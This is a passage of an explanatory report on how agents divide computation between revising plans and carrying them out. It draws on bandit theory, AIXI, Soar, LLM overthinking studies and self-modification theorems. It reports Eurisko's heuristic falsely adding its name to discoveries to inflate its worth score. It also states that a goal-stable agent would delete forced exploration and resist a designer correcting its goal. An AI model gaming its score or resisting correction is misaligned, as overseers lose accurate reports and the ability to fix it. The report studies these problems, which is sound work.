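DeLoop removed nearly all the loops and two thirds of the steps, but the model solved hardly any more tasks and mostly failed sooner. The same training raised the larger Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%, perhaps because it had better alternatives to try once it stopped repeating itself.

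### Rothschild's result

In 108 of Gogleva and colleagues' sessions, the agent never altered the faulty component, and it didn't identify the fault in any of them. The agents had little preference for informative experiments. Before naming a fault, they chose experiments that could separate it from a rival 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice.

Even an agent that chooses optimally can miss the evidence it needs. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed this for a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that the seller often faces, in effect, a two-armed bandit problem.

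A simplified case, in which the seller already knows one of the payoffs, shows how this happens. At a low price, a shop earns 6 from every customer. At a high price, it earns 10 from each customer who buys and nothing from the rest. The shop thinks it equally likely that 80% or only 20% of customers would pay the high price, so profit at that price averages either 8 or 2 per customer. The shop also discounts the future, valuing profit from each customer at 80% of the same profit from the previous one.

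The shop should try the high price on one customer. It expects to earn 5 instead of 6 from that customer, but it may find a price that earns 2 more from every later one. If the customer refuses, the chance that the high price is better falls to 20%, and another try would lose 2.8 on average. An extra 2 from every later customer would be worth 8 in total at this rate of discounting, so a 20% chance of it is worth at most 1.6, which is less than the expected loss. The shop should therefore go back to the low price. It learns nothing about the high price from sales at the low one, so it will never have a reason to try again.

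If the first customer buys, the shop should continue until refusals outnumber sales by one. When the high price is better, there is still a one-in-four chance that this happens at some point, and the shop then earns 6 per customer instead of 8 from then on. A shop that valued each customer at 99% of the one before would wait until refusals outnumbered sales by three, which reduces the chance to 1 in 64. The chance stays above zero as long as the shop discounts the future at all.

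More computation wouldn't help, because no other policy would earn the shop more discounted profit on average, judged by its initial odds. The outcome is a failure only to someone who cares more about later customers than the shop does, or who knows that its initial odds were wrong. Learning can be even rarer when customers respond strategically. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that the seller's best prices then often reveal nothing useful.

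### The dogmatic prior

Rothschild's seller gives up after some bad luck, but an agent's beliefs can also stop it from ever trying an alternative. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent with unlimited computation that considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs a *prior*, which assigns each environment a weight before the agent has seen anything.

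Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad prior can tie AIXI to almost any policy. Take any computable policy π, such as "always schedule the largest order first". Now imagine an environment where everything goes normally while the agent follows π, but the first departure from π brings zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell. Their *dogmatic prior* gives this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and leaves ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary mixture of all environments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then:

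expected reward from departing from π ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. If ε is 0.1, the agent believes there is a 91% chance that departing from π leads to hell. It will stay with a policy that earns 0.11 on average even if another would earn close to 1.

Experience can't correct this belief. While the agent follows π, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees changes the odds between them. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. AIXI already has unlimited computation, so more computation can't solve the problem.

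Leike and Hutter built this prior to show what is possible, and they don't suggest that a designer would choose it. The agent's caution is reasonable given its beliefs. But no one has found a natural prior that AIXI ought to use, so Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a similar result for other classes of environment. A practical agent could have a milder version of the same problem. If the factory program started out nearly certain that stopping the line for a trial would wreck the machines, years of normal production would give it no reason to doubt this.

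### The competency trap

An agent may also stay with a worse method because practice has made it good at that method. March (1991) argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that an organisation can become so skilled at an inferior activity that it excludes better ones it has little experience with. Each success makes the organisation use the activity more, which increases its skill and makes further success more likely. Levitt and March had described this effect, usually called the *competency trap*, in 1988.

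Suppose the factory makes 90 parts an hour with its old rule. A new rule would make 60 at first, then gain one part an hour for every hour of use until it reached 120. A program that compares only present output will reject the new rule, but one that looks ahead will find that the new rule's total output catches up with the old rule's after 60 hours. Now suppose the program first improves the old rule to 110 parts an hour. The new rule is still better in the end, but its total output now takes 180 hours to catch up. Looking ahead therefore solves only part of the problem. With 100 hours left, the program should keep the improved old rule, even though it should have switched earlier.

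March also modelled how an organisation can lose the ability to learn. In his model, reality consists of 30 statements, each true or false. Fifty people hold beliefs about them, and so does the organisation, whose beliefs March calls its code. People gradually adopt the code, and the organisation updates the code by learning from people whose beliefs are more accurate. Over time everyone comes to agree, whether or not they are right, and learning stops. The code ended up most accurate when the organisation learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it, because their differing beliefs gave the organisation something to learn from.

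March then gave each fact a 2% probability of changing in every period. The code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because members who agreed about everything could no longer correct one another. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced 10% of the members in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the members they replaced, but some were right where the code was wrong.

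The analogy with a single agent holds for the effect of practice. An agent that gets better at what it already does has less reason to try something else, and it gets quicker and clearer feedback on familiar methods than on new ones. The analogy is weaker for agreement. Nobody in March's model observes reality directly, whereas an agent sees the results of its own actions. A single agent also has no dissenting members unless it keeps several strategies, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does in its archive. And a program can save its old strategy and restore it exactly, so switching is less risky for it than for an organisation whose staff would forget their old skills. March's people follow fixed learning rules, so his model doesn't show that an agent that plans ahead would fall into the trap.

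### Remedies and their costs

A progress monitor compares results with what the plan should have achieved, and makes the agent reconsider if they fall short. *Beyond Memory* (2026) adds a check of the agent's beliefs against the evidence, and a recovery procedure for when the agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) requires an agent to link each change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. Without this rule, the planning agent it studied formed and tested hypotheses but never explicitly updated its beliefs.

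Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that independent checks of this kind would have reached most of the failures they studied, although they didn't run any. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Monitoring takes computation at every check and causes false alarms. When the two explanations in Gogleva and colleagues' tests predicted almost the same result, the models often treated that result as evidence and wrongly changed their conclusions in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger signs of trouble. OpenHands, a system for running coding agents, reports that an agent is stuck only after the same action has given the same result four times in a row, by which point the agent has wasted at least three steps. When the current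 strategy is performing as expected, a monitor also can't detect that an untried one would do better.

*Forced exploration* deals with that case by making the agent try other options at set intervals or at random. Suppose the shop has settled on the low price but must charge every hundredth customer the high one. If the high price is worse, each trial loses 4, and the trials together reduce total profit by less than 1%. If the high price is better, the shop will need on average fewer than two trials, or about 167 customers, to return to even odds, and it should then start using the high price again. A designer has to impose this rule, because the shop expects each trial to lose more than it gains and so wouldn't adopt the rule by itself.

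Leike and Hutter mention added exploration as a remedy for AIXI too. It is much riskier there, because if the danger the agent predicts is real, a single trial leads to permanent ruin. Added exploration is therefore suitable only where the agent can recover from a bad trial.

Random errors in an agent's observations can sometimes keep it from getting stuck in one strategy. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied a language model controlling a robot that had to open a mechanical puzzle box. The model succeeded less often when it got caught in loops, and it looped less when its observations contained more errors. But deliberately giving an agent false observations would be a crude remedy, because the agent needs accurate observations to judge its plan.

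A designer can also reserve a share of the computation for working out alternatives, so that the agent has one ready when its plan fails. If the factory reserves 5% of its processor, it predictably loses 5 of its 100 parts an hour. Suppose that without a backup, each failure of its rule halves output for 60 hours while the program looks for a new rule, which loses 3,000 parts. If a backup prevents all that loss, the reserve is worthwhile when the rule fails more often than once every 600 hours. In practice, some backups will fail along with the original rule, and others will be out of date by the time the program needs them. Part of the reserve also has to go to real trials of the new rules.

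## What goes wrong when revision gets too much of the computation

A fixed reserve for working out alternatives limits how much computation an agent can lose to revision. Without such a limit, an agent can keep planning or improving itself and get little or nothing done.

### Leaving the work to a later self

The agent in the *procrastination paradox* never does its job because it always expects to do it later. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reported a theorem about the problem, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrated it with a button. Their agent has to press the button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. At every step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice with the same program at the next step. By default it presses, but it may wait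 if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. It reasons like this:

1. If the agent waits, its successor at the next step will run the same program.
2. The successor will either press the button or find a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
3. If the successor finds such a proof, the proof is correct, so a later successor will press the button.
4. Either way, someone will press the button, so waiting now is as good as pressing it.

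The agent therefore waits. Every later step is exactly the same, so no successor ever presses the button.

The mistake is in the third step, which assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent that uses an ordinary proof system can't make that assumption about a successor with the same system. Its argument for waiting fails, so it takes its default action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle, which stops an agent from approving obviously good rewrites, also protects it from the paradox. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the obstacle and the paradox as separate problems for an agent that has to rely on its future self.

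The agent is safe here only because it presses the button by default. Suppose it instead waited by default and pressed only if it could prove that pressing now was strictly better. To press, it would have to prove that waiting might leave the button unpressed forever, but an agent that trusted its successors would believe that one of them would eventually press it.

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a slightly weaker proof system than its own. Fallenstein and Soares give an example that is strong enough for seven handovers. In the button problem, this agent could wait up to seven times, but the last successor would have no weaker successor to rely on and would press the button.

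The delay has no limit if every version can vouch for the next one and the chain never ends. Yudkowsky credits Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with a theorem that if each proof system in an endless series proves the next one sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. Roughly, they can be true only of a number system with extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones (1, 2, 3 and so on). An agent with such a system can prove, without contradicting itself, that someone will press the button at some step n. But n may be one of the extra numbers, in which case step n never arrives.

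A more limited kind of trust avoids this. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless series of sound systems in which each proves the next one sound, but only for claims that something holds at every time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". If such a claim is false, it fails at some definite time. But no amount of waiting can show that "someone will press the button eventually" is false. So an agent using these systems can trust its successors to avoid a disaster, but not to eventually complete a task.

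The paradox doesn't depend on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle ran into the paradox in almost the same form. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next, but a designer would still need to check that such agents eventually act.

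A deadline stops the postponement because the last version of the agent has no successor. But the agent may still wait until the final step, since every earlier version can correctly predict that the last one will press. Penalizing delay works better. If the button loses 1% of its value at every step, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent cannot soundly prove that waiting is as good. A 1% risk of breaking down before the next step has the same effect.

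### When waiting is always slightly better

The procrastinating agent has a false belief about what its successors will do. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows that an agent with only true beliefs can also postpone its reward forever. The agent can collect a reward once, and collecting at cycle k gives it (k − 1)/k, which is 0 at the first cycle, 0.5 at the second and 0.99 at the hundredth. If the agent will live for m cycles, it should collect at cycle m. If it will live forever, it never collects, because waiting one more cycle always gives a larger reward.

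*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example closer to the choice between revision and execution. An agent that works for √l days in a row earns l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 and then take 100 off. If it alternated between two days of work and four of holiday, it would get only about 73 days off. So an agent with a finite life should do all its work first, just as the factory should do all its improving first. But an agent with an endless life can always earn a longer holiday by working another day, so it never stops working.

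An agent with a finite life can make the same mistake if it always plans the same distance ahead. In the version of the factory where each hour of improvement raises output by 5%, a program with 200 hours left should improve its method for 180 hours and produce parts for the last 20. If it always assumes it has 200 hours left, it will make the same plan every hour and never start producing parts.

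In Hutter's example, waiting from cycle k to cycle k + 1 adds 1/(k(k + 1)) to the reward, so we can work out when the agent would collect under different rules.

| Rule the agent follows | When it collects | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit and no loss from waiting | Never | 0 |
| Always looks two cycles ahead | Never | 0 |
| Lives for 1,000 cycles | Cycle 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Each cycle of waiting subtracts 0.01 | Cycle 10 | 0.9, minus 0.09 for waiting |
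| Rewards lose 1% of their value per cycle | Cycle 10 | 0.9, before discounting |
| Rewards lose 0.01% of their value per cycle | Cycle 100 | 0.99, before discounting |

The agent that looks two cycles ahead always plans to collect at the next cycle, then postpones when that cycle comes. The discounted agents avoid this because the best time to collect stays the same as they approach it. With a discount factor of γ per cycle, that time is about 1/√(1 − γ). It gets later as the discount weakens, and with no discount there is no best time.

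Discounting stops an agent from waiting forever, but it can also keep the agent from ever finding a better strategy, because the agent ignores rewards that are far enough away. Hutter calculates that an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 can't plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. For any fixed factor below 1, even an agent that learns as well as possible can settle permanently on the worse arm of a bandit, as Rothschild's shop does.

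One alternative Hutter discusses is to tie the discount to the agent's age, for example by giving cycle k a weight of about 1/k<sup>2</sup>. The agent's horizon then lengthens in proportion to its age, its plans stay consistent, and in bandit problems it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the best arm from the start. A young agent is very impatient under this rule, and in the example above it would collect at cycle 2. Lengthening the horizon with age isn't enough by itself. According to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, a horizon set at the square of the agent's age can lead to very poor behaviour.

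Some kinds of discounting cause procrastination. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, an agent counts a delay that starts now more heavily than one that starts later. Suppose the factory program gives full weight to this hour, half weight to the next and a third to the one after. A repair would lose 10 parts in the hour it takes and gain 16 in the following hour. Starting now is worth −10 + 8 = −2, while starting in an hour is worth −5 + 5.3 = 0.3, so the program decides to start in an hour. An hour later the sums are the same, and it puts the repair off again. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) produced this kind of procrastination in a simulated agent.

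An agent that never stops can also lose what it has gained. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a gambler whose winnings grow each time a coin lands heads and vanish when it lands tails. A careless calculation assigns infinite expected value to never quitting, but a gambler who never quits is certain to lose everything.

### Learned rules that slow an agent down

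Even when an agent stops revising itself and gets to work, its changes may have made it slower. In the 1980s, Steven Minton and others studied this problem with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned from its own searches. After solving a problem or reaching a dead end, PRODIGY worked out why a choice had been right or wrong and turned the explanation into a general rule. The next time the rule applied, PRODIGY could make the choice without searching.

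But PRODIGY had to check whether a rule applied before it could use it, and it had to keep checking even when the answer was usually no. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required that the total benefit of using a rule exceed the total cost of checking it. Researchers call the risk that learned rules fail this test the *utility problem*. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, had PRODIGY estimate both sides from experience. The net value of a rule per decision is:

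(time saved when the rule applies × how often it applies) − time to check the rule

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds of search when it applies, applies in 5% of decisions and takes 12 milliseconds to check at every decision. It saves an average of 10 milliseconds of search per decision, less than the 12 spent checking it, so the agent should delete it even though it saves time whenever it applies. If the agent could rewrite the rule so that checking took 4 milliseconds, the rule would save a net 6 milliseconds per decision. If learning and rewriting the rule took 3 seconds, the agent would have to make 500 decisions to recover that time.

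Rules that each save time on their own can also lose time when combined. Suppose two rules each take 6 milliseconds per decision to check and save 10 by avoiding the same search. Either rule alone gains the agent 4 milliseconds. With both, the agent still saves only 10 but spends 12 on checking, so it loses 2. An agent that adopts every rule that looks worthwhile by itself can therefore get slower as it adds rules, and it has to test them in combination to find out.

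### Expensive chunks in Soar

*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) measures the effect in Soar, a system meant to be capable of general intelligence. When Soar gets stuck, it sets a subgoal, works on it, and stores the result as a new rule, called a *chunk*, so that it won't have to repeat the work. The paper compares the number of steps Soar took, and the time per step, before and after learning. The table shows these figures as rounded ratios.

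| Task | Steps before learning ÷ steps after | Time per step after ÷ time before | Overall speed after learning (before = 1) | Chunks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 10 |
| Water jug | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 11 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Farmer | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 14 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.99 | 11 |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 | 14 |
| Two queens | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 | 3 |
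| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 | 5 |

Learning reduced the number of steps in all eight tasks. On the magic square, Soar needed less than a sixth as many steps, but each took 25 times as long, so the whole task took four times as long as before learning. Only five chunks caused the slowdown. The number of chunks mattered much less than how much computation it took to match each one against the contents of Soar's working memory.

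Before learning, Soar could use its knowledge to search only the promising options. Matching a chunk allows no such shortcuts, because Soar has to find every possible way of satisfying all the chunk's conditions. If each of D conditions can match in B ways, the number of partial matches is:

B + B<sup>2</sup> + … + B<sup>D</sup>

If each condition can be matched in only one way, a chunk with 10 conditions needs 10 partial matches. If each can be matched in two ways, the same chunk needs 2,046, and a chunk with 20 conditions needs about 2.1 million. A chunk can therefore replace a short, well-directed search with a long, undirected one.

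Tambe and colleagues found that between half and three quarters of the extra work came from checking the conditions in a bad order. They wrote a program to find the best order, and using that order made the steps in the four slow tasks two to three times faster. But the program could take up to an hour to order the conditions of a single rule, so Soar couldn't use it while working.

They solved this by restricting how designers could describe tasks to Soar. They banned attributes with several values at once, such as a list of all the blocks on a table, because these let a condition match in more than one way. The work of matching a chunk then grows only in proportion to its size, but some tasks become more awkward to describe. The restriction also limits only the work a chunk can require, and doesn't guarantee that the chunk will be useful. Minton's test covers both the work and the usefulness,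 but the agent has to use a rule for a while before it can measure it.

Learning slowed only these four tasks out of several dozen in Soar's history, so the results don't suggest that it generally does harm. But they do show that an agent has to measure total time or reward, because it can take fewer steps and still perform worse. The same applies to a language-model agent that adds notes to its own instructions. A 300-token note adds 12,000 tokens of input over a 40-step task, whether or not the agent ever needs it.

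### Improvements that corrupt the score

Measuring the results doesn't help if the agent's revisions change the measurement. Douglas Lenat ran into this problem in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program that looked for discoveries in several fields by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. It could also write new heuristics and edit old ones. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to something valuable, and Eurisko was more likely to use heuristics with high scores.

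In Lenat's account, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote soon reached nearly the highest possible worth. He couldn't see why until he watched it run and found that it waited for another heuristic to make a valuable discovery, then added its own name to the list of discoverers.

False credit of this kind also takes computation from the heuristics that made the discoveries. Suppose ten heuristics have each earned 10 points, and the program divides its time in proportion to points, so each gets a tenth. If an eleventh heuristic attaches its name to every discovery, it gets 100 points and half the time, and the other ten get a twentieth each.

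Lenat found this difficult to prevent, because Eurisko's heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote in the same code. He eventually made a small part of the program that they could not edit. Hyperagents and SelfSearch have similar protection. The success-story algorithm makes the trick of adding a name to a list less useful, because it judges changes by the whole agent's reward, which the added name does not increase.

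Protected code keeps the agent from rewriting its evaluator, but the agent may still find ways to get high scores without doing its task well. The protection also prevents the agent from correcting a bad evaluator. In principle, a Gödel machine could correct its evaluator safely, but only if its axioms stated its goal correctly.

More revision can make scores misleading even if nothing interferes with them. Suppose an agent makes 50 variants of itself, none better than the original, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task. If it tests every variant on 10 tasks, there is a 94% chance that at least one will solve 8 or more. That variant would appear to raise the success rate from 50% to at least 80%, though it is no better than the original. The more variants the agent tries, the higher the best score is likely to be by luck alone, so an agent that revises itself a lot also has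 to use more computation to retest the top scorers.

### Overthinking in language-model agents

Language-model agents can do too much revision within a single task, by reasoning about what might happen when they could act and find out. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this with 19 models on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They defined *overthinking* as relying too much on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They looked for three patterns:

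- **Analysis paralysis.** The agent makes more and more elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- **Rogue actions.** After an error, the agent issues several actions at once, each of which depends on the success of the one before.
- **Premature disengagement.** The agent stops because it predicts that its solution works, or that it can't succeed, without checking.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the records of about 4,000 runs on a scale from 0 to 10, without being told whether each run had succeeded. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts, but the experts scored only 20 runs.

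Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason at length, and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. The reasoning models overthought more, with an average score of 3.5 compared with 2.2 for the others. But these are comparisons between models, and a weak model may both overthink and fail because it doesn't understand the software. Smaller models did tend to have higher overthinking scores, which fits this explanation.

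Comparing runs of the same model gives better evidence. Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 at low and high reasoning effort, then tried picking the run with the lowest overthinking score from several low-effort runs.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scored of two runs, low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scored of three runs, low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
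| One run, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Choosing between two runs at random would have left the success rate at about 21%, so the overthinking score helps pick the better run. The costs are multiples of $400, so they don't seem to include the computation for scoring the runs.

The table also shows that more reasoning helped, since the solve rate was 8 points higher at high effort than at low effort. The average overthinking score was also slightly lower at high effort, at 2.4 compared with 2.8. The damage therefore doesn't seem to come from the amount of reasoning. An agent overthinks, in the sense used here, when it reasons even briefly about an error message it has imagined, but not when it reasons at length about one it has just received.

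Much of the problem may also have come from how the agent issued its commands. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 use its built-in tool-calling format instead of one learned from examples in its instructions, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. No method in the table achieved as large a gain. The researchers doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because the same change raised o1's score on another benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

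The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may balance deliberation and action better. Later experiments confirm that too much deliberation can do harm, but they suggest other causes. Paglieri and colleagues' agents seem to have done worse because they changed their plans too often, and GPT-6.1-sol seems to have done worse because live games continued while it reasoned. The models that Gogleva and colleagues tested sought feedback but often misread it, so making them act sooner would not have helped much.

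## Whether a maximiser can adapt when its plan fails

An agent with a single goal could be unable to adapt when its plan fails if it puts all its computation into that plan. The factory program's only goal is to make parts, and searching for a new schedule makes none. If it treated every second of search as a loss, it would spend all its processor time on its current schedule and have no alternative when a new mix of orders jammed the line.

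The program can change its plan without changing its goal, and this worry confuses the two. The program values its schedule only for the parts it expects the schedule to produce, so it has no reason to keep the schedule once it learns that the schedule has stopped working. It values revision in the same way, so it will spend an hour searching instead of producing if it expects the search to add more parts.

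Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that agents with almost any goal will want to improve themselves. His example is a robot that values only winning chess games. It has to find and install a more efficient search algorithm only once, but the algorithm helps in every later game. He also proposes a *resource balance principle* for dividing resources, including computation, among the parts of an agent. The agent should move computation to the parts where a little more would add the most expected utility, until a little more would add the same amount in every part.

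When the factory's schedule fails completely, another minute spent carrying it out adds nothing, so by this principle the program should move all its computation to search. But the principle can mislead when gains arrive all at once instead of gradually, as can valuing one computation at a time. An agent that looked only one hour ahead would never start a search that takes five hours and produces nothing until the end.

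*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts related arguments by Omohundro in mathematical form. Its model has an agent in a universe divided into regions, and the agent chooses the sequence of actions that leads to the final state it values most. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but can take resources from it without any lasting loss. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes taking some. In the paper's toy example, an agent that wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about burns nearly all the bits in the region it doesn't care about to get energy for turning 0s into 1s.

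The theorem is about gathering resources, and it supports the claim that a maximiser will use whatever means serve its goal. It does not cover revising plans. The agent in the model knows how the universe will respond to every action and chooses its whole plan at the start, so the plan never fails unexpectedly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave agents with limited computation to future work.

### A plan that fails partway

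A maximiser can have good reason to adapt and still fail to. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to work, and its plan yields 10 units an hour until it permanently stops working at hour 40. Five hours of search using the whole processor would find another plan that yields 8 units an hour, but the search is useful only after the failure, because it depends on what went wrong. Output falls in proportion to the processing used for anything other than carrying out a plan.

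| How the agent divides its processing | Output before the failure | When it finds the new plan | Output afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 400 | Never | 0 | 400 |
| Constant 10% on revision | 360 | Hour 90 | 72 | 432 |
| Constant 50% on revision | 200 | Hour 50 | 200 | 400 |
| 1% on monitoring; all the rest moves to search at the failure, then back to execution | 396 | Hour 45 | 435 | 831 |

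The best constant share, about 21%, yields 545 units, far less than the agent with the monitor in the last row. A share below about 9% does worse than no revision, because the search finishes too late or not at all. The agent with the monitor loses only 4 units before the failure and then searches at almost full speed. An agent that knew exactly when its plan would fail, and so needed no monitor, would make 840 units.

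A maximiser wouldn't always choose the monitor, because the monitor would reduce output from 1,000 units to 990 if the plan never failed. The monitor is worth having if the agent thinks the plan has at least a 2.3% chance of failing as described. A dogmatic prior could make an agent nearly certain that its plan couldn't fail, and that agent would not choose the monitor.

Recovery in this example depends on four conditions:

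- **The agent detects the failure.** Otherwise it keeps carrying out a plan that produces nothing.
- **It is free to move the split.** If search could use only the monitor's 1% of the processor, it would take 500 hours.
- **It has an alternative within reach.** If the search needed 60 hours of the whole processor, the agent would run out of time.
- **It has enough time and resources left.** If the work ended at hour 45, the search would finish three minutes too late.

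If any of these is missing, the agent makes 396 units, which is 4 fewer than if it had never monitored its plan. A fixed goal doesn't provide any of them, and it gives the agent a reason to arrange them in advance only if the agent foresees that it may need them.

The agent may also notice the failure late. Each hour of delay loses about 8 units, so an agent that notices after ten hours makes 752. It could notice 36 hours late and still make more than it would with the best constant share. Every false alarm that sets off a full search while the plan is working loses 50 units, about as much as noticing a real failure six hours late. If the agent's counter kept showing 10 units an hour after production had stopped, the agent would never start its search.

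An irreversible loss is worse because noticing it immediately may not help. If the failure destroys half the processor, the search takes twice as long and the new plan runs at half speed, so the total falls to about 594. If the failure destroys something that every alternative plan needs, the total is 396 again.

The agent then has to do its revision before the plan fails. Suppose 20 hours of checking at the start would reveal the danger and let the agent avoid it, making 800 units for certain. Without the check, it would make 1,000 units if the plan worked and 400 if it failed, so the check is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above one in three. A maximiser that put the chance at 20% would expect 880 units without the check, so it would skip it. If its estimate was right, it would end up with only 400 units one time in five.

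### Whether the agent keeps its goal

Moving computation to search doesn't change the agent's program, but some failures require a new planning method. An agent that can rewrite its planner may also be able to rewrite its goal, and if it stops pursuing the original goal, a new plan won't help achieve that goal.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expects goal-directed agents to deliberate carefully before they modify themselves, because a mistake that changed their goals would affect everything they did afterwards. He thinks they will usually protect their goals, but describes three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the goal itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a long goal description that it never expects to use. And an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let others see it, in order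 to deter attackers.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's general argument into theorems. At every step, the agent in the paper chooses an action and the policy it will follow from the next step on. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The paper compared three ways for the agent to evaluate these choices.

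| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow in the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Has no preference between rewriting itself and not, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

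In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest value. The hedonistic agent makes the change because it judges the future by the new function, which rates every outcome as perfect. The realistic agent predicts that it would then stop trying to win. It judges that outcome by its current goal, so it keeps its original utility function.

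For a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, Everitt and colleagues proved that at every later time t:

Q<sub>1</sub>(h, π<sub>t</sub>(h)) = Q<sub>1</sub>(h, π<sub>1</sub>(h))

Here h is everything that has happened so far, π<sub>1</sub> is the original policy and π<sub>t</sub> is the current one. Q<sub>1</sub> is the expected value of an action, judged by the original goal. However many times the agent has rewritten itself, its next action is as good as the one its original policy would have chosen. An optimal agent wouldn't adopt a rewrite that would lead to a worse action in some situation it might face, because adopting it would lower the agent's expected value now. The result doesn't cover situations that the agent's own choices rule out, where a rewritten policy may act badly.

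Hibbard (2012, *Model-based Utility Functions*) had already proved that such an agent never rewrites itself if it accepts only rewrites that are strictly better. The newer theorem also covers agents that may choose an equally good rewrite.

Both results show that an agent free to change itself can keep its goal. They show much less about how it recovers from a failed plan, because an optimal policy already contains the best response to every possible failure. An agent that switches to its backup is still following the same policy. Likewise, Everitt and colleagues' model doesn't count ordinary learning algorithms as self-modification, even though they change what the agent does in a given situation. An agent with a limited processor doesn't start with all the best responses and has to compute them as it goes. Hibbard notes that an agent might modify itself to get more computing resources,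 but his framework leaves this out.

A stable goal can also make an agent less able to adapt. Everitt and colleagues point out that forced exploration typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. The shop that has to charge every hundredth customer the high price would delete that rule if it could, and lose its chance to discover that the high price is better. For the same reason, a realistic agent would resist a designer who tried to correct a mistake in its goal.

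### Rewrites by an imperfect agent

The theorem requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. Their *ε-optimiser* chooses actions and rewrites whose expected value is at most ε below the best available. The agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step and has a discount factor of γ per step. From step t onwards, its expected loss compared with the original policy can be as large as:

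min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows with t because a loss δ at step t counts for only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ at the start. The agent can overlook any rewrite that lowers its present value by less than ε, which may include one that leads to a distant disaster. The second term is the most the agent could earn from step t on, so the loss cannot exceed it.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, so the agent can earn at most 100 from any point on.

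| Steps since the start | Largest possible expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 15 |
| 688 or more | 100 |

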